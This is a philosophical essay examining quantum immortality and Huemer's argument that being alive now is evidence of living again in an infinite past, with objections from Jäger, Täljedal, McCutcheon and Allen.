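The total weight of the branches on which you are alive falls over time. If you have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, that weight is about 0.35 after ten years and 0.005 after fifty. A few of these branches may remain however long you wait, but their weight shrinks towards zero. This is an objection to the argument that you should always expect to find yourself alive because there is nothing to experience on a branch where you are dead.

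*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* distinguishes the question of what you should expect to happen from the question of where you should expect to find yourself. Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace give full weight to the branches on which you die. The paper replies that the second question concerns only the branches on which you have a successor. It argues that anyone who rejects this must accept either a deeper fact about personal identity or an extra rule about what it is rational to value.

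The reply is weaker than it looks, because the second question already assumes that you survive. Suppose the surviving branches have a total weight of 0.35, and you are healthy on branches with a weight of 0.07. If you are alive, the chance that you are healthy is 0.07 divided by 0.35, or 20 per cent. Your chance of being alive is still 35 per cent, not 100. The paper itself accepts that the Born rule gives the right answer to questions about what will happen, including whether a person survives.

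Chance duplicates in endless time have no such weights, because their number grows without limit and physics provides no total to divide by. Neither case gives anyone a reason to risk their life. In the many-worlds interpretation, the branches where a danger kills someone have a total weight equal to the chance of death in ordinary physics, and the people left behind on those branches suffer the same loss. In endless time, a later duplicate neither prevents the death nor comforts those who grieve.

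## Whether being alive now is evidence that you will live again

Philosophers disagree about whether a later duplicate would be you, and Huemer uses probability to try to avoid the disagreement. His article in *Noûs* (published online in 2019 and in print in 2021) divides theories of persons into two kinds. On a permissive theory, the conditions for being you can occur more than once, so you can live again after a complete break. On a restrictive theory, they can't, perhaps because a person's life has to be continuous in space and time or because only one particular event could have brought you into existence.

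Huemer argues that if the past is infinite and a restrictive theory is true, the probability that you would be alive now is zero. Since you are alive now, he concludes that either the past is finite or you can live more than once. If you can, the right conditions will recur, given endless time. The argument works even if you found permissive theories implausible beforehand, as long as you gave them some credence above zero.

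The argument depends on two claims about evidence. One is the Bayesian rule that evidence supports a hypothesis if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The other is that the description of some evidence has to include you and the present moment. Suppose you toss a coin ten times and get ten heads. This doesn't support the idea that people are tossing coins all over the universe, because other coins have no effect on yours. If you left out that this coin did it just now, and said only that "a coin somewhere landed heads ten times", the evidence would support that idea, since ten heads in a row is almost certain to turn up among millions of coins.

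Huemer says that your evidence is likewise that you are alive now, not just that someone like you lives at some time. He accepts that, on a permissive theory, a person exactly like you is no more likely to exist today, but he claims that this person is more likely to be you.

### The lemma on unrepeatable events

Huemer first proves a lemma, or preliminary result, about any event that meets three conditions:

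1. The event can happen at most once.
2. The past is infinite.
3. Before you consider the evidence, the event is no more likely to happen at any given time than at any earlier time.

The probability that such an event happens in the present century is zero. If it were 1 per cent, the third condition would require at least 1 per cent for every earlier century. Because the event can't happen twice, these probabilities add up, and the total for the last 200 centuries would be at least 200 per cent, which is impossible. Any other figure above zero also gives an impossible total over enough centuries, as it did for infinitely many duplicates.

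Huemer then takes the event to be the start of your life. Restrictive theories meet the first condition, and he argues that you were no more likely, in advance, to live in this century than in any earlier one. So if the past is infinite, the probability that you would live in this century is zero on a restrictive theory.

He compares this with being kidnapped by one of two demons. The first tosses a fair coin ten times and releases you only if every toss lands heads, which has a chance of 1/1024. The second tosses a coin infinitely many times within an hour and releases you only if every toss lands heads, which has a chance of zero. So if you find yourself free, you can be certain that the first demon took you, even if you had thought the odds against that were a million to one.

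The lemma rules out the combination of an infinite past and a restrictive theory, but it doesn't determine which of the two to give up. Suppose your credence is 50 per cent in an infinite past and 10 per cent in a permissive theory, and you treat them as independent. You then start with 45 per cent credence in the combination that Huemer rules out. If your being alive now is equally likely under the other combinations, your credence should rise from 10 to 18 per cent in a permissive theory and from 50 to 91 per cent in a finite past. For someone who starts with these views, Huemer's argument is mainly evidence that time had a beginning. It strongly supports living again only for someone who is already confident that the past is infinite, and cosmology doesn't justify that confidence.

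### Whether every century deserves the same probability

Under ordinary probability theory, if each century has probability zero, the probability that you will ever be born is also zero. On Huemer's assumptions, then, someone who believes in an infinite past should be certain in advance that, if you can live only once, you will never live. Jäger (2021), in *Immortal Beauty*, notes that finitely additive probabilities avoid this conclusion, since they allow every century to have probability zero even if you are likely to be born at some time. The lemma still holds, because its proof adds the probabilities of only finitely many centuries.

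A defender of restrictive theories could reject the third condition instead. They could say that, although the past is infinite, your probability of being born is 1/6 in this century, 1/12 in the last, 1/20 in the one before and so on. These add up to 1/2, so you have an even chance of having been born by now. The figures correspond to Papaioannou's lottery run backwards. If you have not been born earlier, your chance of being born is 1/4 in this century, 1/9 in the last and 1/16 in the one before.

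Those numbers are consistent, but Huemer would call them arbitrary because they favour the present. He grants that someone who knows nothing about the mass of the universe has to give less credence to larger masses, since the possible masses have no upper limit. Huemer thinks this is reasonable because 3 grams is intrinsically different from 10⁵⁶ grams, but one century is intrinsically like another, and time has no natural zero from which to count. Also, the universe must have exactly one mass, whereas you might never have been born, or might be born more than once. He concludes that we should either give every century probability zero or accept many lives, rather than favour the present.

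Another objection concerns the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal credence if you have no reason to favour any of them. The rule can give conflicting answers when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities. If all you know about a cube is that its sides are at most 2 centimetres long, the chance that they are under 1 centimetre is 1/2 when you treat equal ranges of length as equally likely, but 1/8 when you treat equal ranges of volume as equally likely. Huemer replies that time has only one natural division, into intervals of equal length.

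That reply is fair for any finite period. Over infinite time, the rule fails for the same reason that you can't use it to work out which of infinitely many duplicates you are. Huemer treats the resulting zero probabilities as a fact about restrictive theories, but they could equally be a sign that the rule doesn't apply to infinite time.

### Whether every time would be equally surprising

You could have made Huemer's argument in whatever century you lived. If every possible date of birth is equally surprising, perhaps none should surprise you. Huemer gives the example of ten coin tosses that land heads, tails, heads, heads, then five tails and a head. That sequence had a 1/1024 chance, but so did every other, so it should not surprise anyone.

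Huemer answers that evidence favours one theory over another if it is more probable on the first, whether or not it is surprising compared with other things you might have seen. He is right about this. If you had already suspected that a machine was set to produce exactly that sequence, seeing it would multiply the odds of your suspicion against a fair coin by 1,024.

The same point answers one of the objections in Täljedal's *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality* (2020). Täljedal distinguishes zero meaning nothing from zero meaning vanishingly small. He says the probability of living in any particular century of an infinite history is zero only in the second sense, so your being alive doesn't contradict a restrictive theory. But Huemer needs only that your being alive is far more probable on one theory than on the other, and a vanishingly small number is infinitely smaller than 1/1024.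 Jäger also considers replacing the zeros with infinitely small numbers and finds that it makes no important difference.

Täljedal has a better objection to the other half of the comparison. Even if you live infinitely many times, he argues, your lives take up only part of infinite time, and dividing one infinity by another gives no definite probability of being alive in a given century. Huemer needs that probability to be above zero, which infinitely many lives don't guarantee. If you lived in centuries 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, you would be alive in only a thousand of the first million centuries and a million of the first trillion, and the proportion would keep shrinking towards zero. Huemer therefore needs your lives to recur at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero. They would in a system that meets the conditions of Poincaré's theorem, as *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*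 points out, but they might not in an expanding universe.

### Whether the same raindrop must fall again

One could apply Huemer's reasoning to anything that happens, such as a raindrop hitting your window. That particular drop can hit it at that moment of its fall only once, and it was no more likely in advance to do so now than in some earlier century. If the past is infinite, the lemma gives the event a probability of zero. It happened anyway, so by Huemer's reasoning it seems that the very same event must be repeatable. Täljedal complains more generally that, on this reasoning, "nothing exists that does not exist forever".

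Huemer, in *Disembodied Souls Are People, Too*, a chapter published in 2024, replies to a version of this objection about a table. He says that what counts as the same table is a matter of convention. If we adopt a convention on which tables can't return, the probability that this one returns is zero from the start, and no evidence can raise it. He thinks the identity of persons is a deeper fact that convention can't settle. However, in a blog post summarising the chapter, *Disembodied Souls Are People Too*, he allows that perhaps tables do recur infinitely.

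Huemer's other reply is more important. When you look at a table, you are aware of its qualities, such as hardness and blackness, and your evidence would be the same if someone swapped it for an identical table. So your evidence is only that a table of this kind is here, which is not at all improbable. But if someone swapped you for another person with the same qualities, he says, you would have no evidence, because you would not be there.

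This deals with the raindrop, which you also know only by its qualities, but it is less clear that it deals with your own experiences. If you have a headache, you are directly aware of it, and that particular episode of pain happens only once, even if you have one that feels exactly the same next week. By Huemer's reasoning, an infinite past would then show that the same episode can recur. He could answer that your evidence is only "I am in pain now", which doesn't refer to a particular episode. But a critic could likewise say that your evidence is only that someone with these experiences is alive now, whoever that is. Huemer needs a reason to include the person's identity in your evidence but not the pain's.

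### Knowing when you live and knowing what time it is

Jäger's main objection depends on what "now" means in "I am alive now". It could mean whatever moment you are thinking at. In that case, you can be sure you are alive now without checking anything, whereas you can't be sure that you were alive five centuries ago. You would have good reason to treat the present differently from the past, and the third condition of the lemma would fail.

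Alternatively, "now" could name one particular century, T. Before you consider any evidence, you have no more reason to expect a life in T than in any other century, so the third condition is plausible. But then you have learned both that you are alive in T and that T is the present century. Jäger argues that the second fact cancels the support that the first gives to the hypothesis that you live many times.

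He explains this with a lottery of 100 tickets, in which either one ticket wins or ten do. The game master knows which tickets win, picks one of the winners at random and reveals that it is number 34. You learn nothing about the number of winners from this, because you were equally likely to hear "34" in either case. If there are ten winners, ticket 34 has a 1/10 chance of being one of them and the game master then has a 1/10 chance of picking it, so the chance that you hear "34" is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. If there is only one winner, ticket 34 has a 1/100 chance of being it and the game master is then certain to reveal it, so the chance is 1/100 × 1 = 1/100. The announcement can seem to be evidence for ten winners if you consider only the chance that ticket 34 wins and ignore how the game master chose it.

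Next, Jäger considers a universe that lasts 100 centuries, in which you live in either one century or ten. The calculation is the same:

| | One life | Ten lives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that you live in century T | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| Chance that T is the present century, if you live in T | 1 | 1/10 |
| Chance of both | 1/100 | 1/100 |

If you live ten times instead of once, you are ten times as likely to have a life in century T, but the chance that the life in T is your present one is only one in ten. In general, if you live in k of n centuries, the chance that you have a life in T and are living it now is k/n × 1/k, which is 1/n for any k.

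Jäger finds that in an infinite universe both theories give the total evidence a probability of zero, so the evidence favours neither. Strictly, Bayes's rule gives no answer when the evidence has probability zero on every theory, because it requires dividing zero by zero. But the two probabilities are exactly equal in a finite universe of any length, so it would be strange if the evidence favoured many lives only when the universe was infinite.

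Huemer's reasoning would work in some situations. Jäger imagines an alien who lends you a "Cosmic Demoscope", a database of everyone alive in each century. You pick a century at random, look it up and find your name. In the universe of 100 centuries, this is ten times more likely if you live ten times than if you live once, so finding your name is evidence that you live many times. This works because you chose the century without regard to whether you were alive in it. You can't choose the present century that way, because you can only find yourself in a century in which you are alive.

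Huemer could deny that "T is the present century" is a separate piece of information. Jäger replies with David Lewis's thought experiment about a god who knows every fact about what exists and what each individual is like, but doesn't know which individual he is. Similarly, a god could know everything that happens in every century without knowing which century it is now. If these are real gaps in knowledge, learning which century it is must add information.

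### Sleeping Beauty and Immortal Beauty

Jäger's calculation assumes that merely being alive now, whatever century it is, isn't evidence for many lives over one. Some philosophers would reject this assumption because of their views on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and scientists toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is or how the coin landed. What credence should she then have in heads?

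Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because a third of the awakenings would follow heads in the long run. A thousand runs of the experiment would produce, on average, about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails.

Jäger argues that thirders should accept a striking conclusion about reincarnation. In his case of Immortal Beauty, God creates a universe with an infinite past and future and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Beauty lives in a single century. If it lands tails, she lives in infinitely many, with no first or last life. When she is alive, God tells her about the arrangement but not about the coin. Jäger connects this to the original puzzle by changing one detail at a time:

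1. If the coin lands heads, the scientists wake Beauty on either Monday or Tuesday, and she doesn't know which they have chosen. This shouldn't affect her credence in heads.
2. Beauty doesn't exist on Sunday, and the scientists create her after the toss. When she wakes, she has the same relevant evidence as before.
3. If the coin lands tails, the scientists kill her on Monday and bring her back on Tuesday, instead of putting her to sleep. This is much worse for her, but it tells her nothing about the coin.
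4. The experiment lasts many days, and tails gives her m lives instead of two. A thirder's credence in heads should then be 1/(m + 1).
5. The number of lives becomes infinite, and the credence in heads falls to zero.

With nine lives after tails, for example, the credence in a single life is 1/10, and with 999 lives it is 1/1000. Jäger sees no reason for the pattern not to hold with infinitely many lives. A thirder in Beauty's position should therefore be certain that she will live again, simply because she is alive.

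Some thirders might resist the second step. They work out what Beauty should believe on Monday by updating what she believed on Sunday, but in the new version she had no beliefs on Sunday. Jäger replies that some credences must still be more reasonable than others for someone who has just come into existence, so a method that can't determine which ones is incomplete.

If the number of lives is infinite, any starting credence above zero should become certainty, whereas with any finite number the result depends on the starting credence. Someone who starts with a credence of one in a million that they have a thousand lives should raise it only to about one in a thousand.

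### Who lives the other lives

Jäger shows that Immortal Beauty also works without a coin-tossing God, by describing two possible universes with infinite time. In Lone Mortal, you are the only person who ever exists, and you live once. In Lone Immortal, you are also the only person, but you live infinitely many times and never remember an earlier life. If you are a thirder and know that you are in one of the two, being alive should convince you that you are in Lone Immortal.

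He then compares Lone Immortal with a third universe, Many Mortals, which contains infinitely many people who each live once. Both universes have the same bodies in the same centuries, but the bodies are all yours in Lone Immortal and each belongs to a different person in Many Mortals.

To find out what a thirder should say about this choice, Jäger changes the original puzzle again. If the coin lands tails, the scientists wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday as before. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday and another woman, Twin, on Tuesday. Twin's room looks the same as Beauty's, and the scientists have given her matching memories. There are now two awakenings whichever way the coin lands, and they all feel the same from the inside. The usual reason for answering 1/3, that tails leads to twice as many awakenings, no longer applies, so the answer should be 1/2.

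This shows why Immortal Beauty offers little support for living again. A thirder favours theories with more lives like yours, whoever lives them, and in Immortal Beauty the extra lives all happen to be hers. If two theories agree on how many such lives there are and disagree only about whose they are, a thirder has no reason to favour either.

Jäger thinks our situation is of this second kind. Our beliefs about how many conscious beings the universe contains come mostly from physics and from theories about which bodies are conscious. Deciding that a duplicate in another cycle of the universe is you, rather than someone like you, doesn't add any bodies. So he concludes that even thirders shouldn't treat being alive now as evidence of reincarnation.

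Jäger allows for exceptions. Suppose that consciousness requires an immaterial self and that only finitely many of these exist. If each could live only once, there would be "not enough Egos to go around", and bodies born after they ran out would not be conscious. Being conscious after an infinite past would then be excellent evidence that selves can live more than once. Jäger finds this scenario far-fetched and gives it little weight.

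Huemer would probably reject Jäger's treatment of Twin. He insists that your evidence is about you in particular, and on a restrictive theory most of the people who could have been alive now are not you. This is the central disagreement. If you could have named a person before your birth and predicted that they would live in this century, a correct prediction would support many lives, as it does with the Demoscope. But you never named anyone in advance. Whoever is alive calls themselves "I", and everyone alive in Many Mortals could make Huemer's argument and would be wrong.

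### The infertile parents

*Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, a 2020 preprint by the mathematician Randall McCutcheon, raises a related objection. "I exist now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, so it has a probability of one on both permissive and restrictive theories and can't support either. *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* (2007) examined arguments about God, multiple universes and the likely end of humanity that also take our own existence as evidence.

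Huemer added a reply to this objection in the published version of his article, and McCutcheon quotes it. Huemer says your existence is obviously evidence that your parents were not infertile, even though you never doubted that you existed. He concludes that existence can be evidence, and that whatever explains why it counts in the case of your parents will also explain why it counts in favour of reincarnation.

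McCutcheon answers that the two cases differ because "my parents" refers to different people depending on who is speaking. Perhaps 95 per cent of couples are fertile, but infertile couples have no children to say "my parents", so practically everyone who can say it had fertile parents. Because you exist, you know you belong to this selected group. But the truth of "a restrictive theory of persons is true" doesn't depend on who is speaking. It is true for everyone or for no one, so being one of the speakers doesn't select for or against it.

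The two inferences differ in how often they would mislead people. Nobody goes wrong by reasoning "I exist, so my parents were fertile", but if a restrictive theory is true, everyone who reasons "I exist, so I will live again" is wrong, and an infinite universe contains infinitely many people who could do so. The demon example is like the one about parents, since nobody whom the second demon kidnaps is left to draw the wrong conclusion.

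Huemer also pointed McCutcheon to a story by the philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, which is surely evidence that someone arranged for you to live. McCutcheon agrees, but says your evidence is that you faced fifty marksmen and are still alive, which is much more specific than "I exist now". If you had fainted before they fired and woken with amnesia, you could still say "I exist now", but you would have no reason to suspect a conspiracy.

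McCutcheon supports his general approach with an example about letters. In it, you are the only conscious being in the universe, and a machine prints letters forever. You sleep until it prints a C, wake to see the next letter, then forget it and fall asleep again. On theory A, one letter in a thousand is a C, and an E follows a C a third of the time. On theory B, only one letter in a million is a C, and an E follows a C two-thirds of the time. If you start with equal credence in each theory, then wake and see an E, McCutcheon thinks your credence in theory B should rise to 2/3, because an E is twice as common on theory B among the letters you see.

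Under Theory A, you would see an E 500 times as often over any long period, but McCutcheon disregards this because the times when you are asleep don't matter. He would say the same about the endless centuries in which you are not alive, all of which Huemer counts to arrive at zero.

Someone who always favours theories with more observers would disagree and choose theory A. McCutcheon accepts that being alive can be evidence about a coin toss within the universe that decides how many people exist, but denies that it can be evidence about a theory of the whole universe with the same consequence. His position depends on this distinction, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it hard to see a relevant difference between the two cases. This dispute doesn't help Huemer's argument, because permissive and restrictive theories can imply the same number of observers, and then both approaches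 give the same answer.

In *Secular Reincarnation*, Allen (2025) criticizes Huemer's argument while remaining neutral about which theory of persons is true. He argues that Huemer changes the evidence halfway through, because "I exist now" describes one event on a restrictive theory and a different one on a permissive theory. If the evidence stays the same, Allen says, Huemer cannot show that it is more probable on a permissive theory without assuming what he wants to prove. Huemer could try to meet the first charge by naming the person and the century directly. But he would then face Jäger's objection that he has left out part of the evidence, and that objection supports Allen's second charge.

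### Huemer's extension to souls

Huemer goes much further in his 2024 chapter than in his article. He now holds that you are an immaterial soul that has always existed and always will. On this view, you have lived infinitely many lives and will live infinitely many more, and between them you exist without a body or consciousness. He says the argument from being alive now doesn't assume that souls exist, but supports their existence to the extent that living again requires a soul.

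His separate case for souls rests on three principles about identity. Whether a future person is you must be an objective fact, two people can't both be you, and the answer must not depend on what happens to anyone else. He argues that every physical theory violates at least one of these. If identity depends on having the same body, for example, replacing the body's parts a few at a time leads to a point where whether it is still the same body is only a question of words. If identity depends on psychological continuity, one person could divide into two. If we rule out division by requiring that there be only one successor, whether you survive depends on whether someone else does. Parfit would deny that identity has to meet all three conditions, so anyone who finds Parfit's view convincing has little reason to accept the principles.

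Huemer admits that he doesn't know how similar your lives are to one another, whether you could return as an animal, or what determines when a soul enters a body. You might wait a googolplex years (10^(10^100)) for your next life, or begin it almost at once in another universe. He says we don't remember past lives because memories are stored in the brain and decay with it, so you won't remember this life in the next one. Even if he is right, his kind of reincarnation would neither replay your life nor continue it from its last moments.

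Souls do not rescue the argument from being alive now either. If there are a trillion souls with equal chances and eight billion bodies at a time, each soul has a 0.8 per cent chance of being in one of those bodies. If there are infinitely many souls, the chance is zero even if they can return, so being alive now would no longer favour a permissive theory. If the number of souls is finite and the past is infinite, Huemer's conclusion does follow, because souls that could each be used only once would have run out long ago. This is Jäger's exception, but using it requires showing that the number of souls is finite, and the chapter gives no reason to think it is.

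People often ask Huemer whether his argument also proves that you exist in many places at once, since your being here in infinite space is just as improbable as your being alive now in infinite time. He replies that if you were also on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy, you would notice, because you would see its scenery as well as the Earth's. This is not convincing. He says you don't know about your other lives because their memories belonged to other brains, but a brain on Earth has no access to what a brain in Andromeda sees either. His second reply is that your most basic evidence includes the present time but no particular place. This blocks the parallel, but it relies on your knowing what time it is, and Jäger uses that knowledge against him.

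The chapter repeats the original calculation without discussing the objections that Jäger and Täljedal had published by then. The table shows which of Huemer's premises his critics reject.

| Premise | Who rejects it | Whether the objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| You are no more likely to live now than in any earlier century | Jäger, if "now" means the moment of thinking | Yes, but Huemer can name the century instead |
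| A probability of zero counts against restrictive theories | Täljedal | No, since a vanishingly small probability would count against them too |
| If you live many times, the probability that you live in this century is above zero | Täljedal | Only if your lives become rarer without limit, or have no definite rate |
| "I am alive in this century" is all the relevant evidence | Jäger | Yes, since you also know which century it is |
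| "I exist now" can favour one theory of persons over another | McCutcheon | Yes, if both theories contain equally many lives like yours |
| The evidence is the same on both theories, and more probable on a permissive one | Allen | Yes on the second point, for Jäger's reason |

Huemer's replies about surprise and tables are sound, and the example of the infertile parents shows that your existence can be evidence for some things. But these replies don't answer Jäger, who can accept them all and still conclude that being alive now is equally probable whether you live once or many times.
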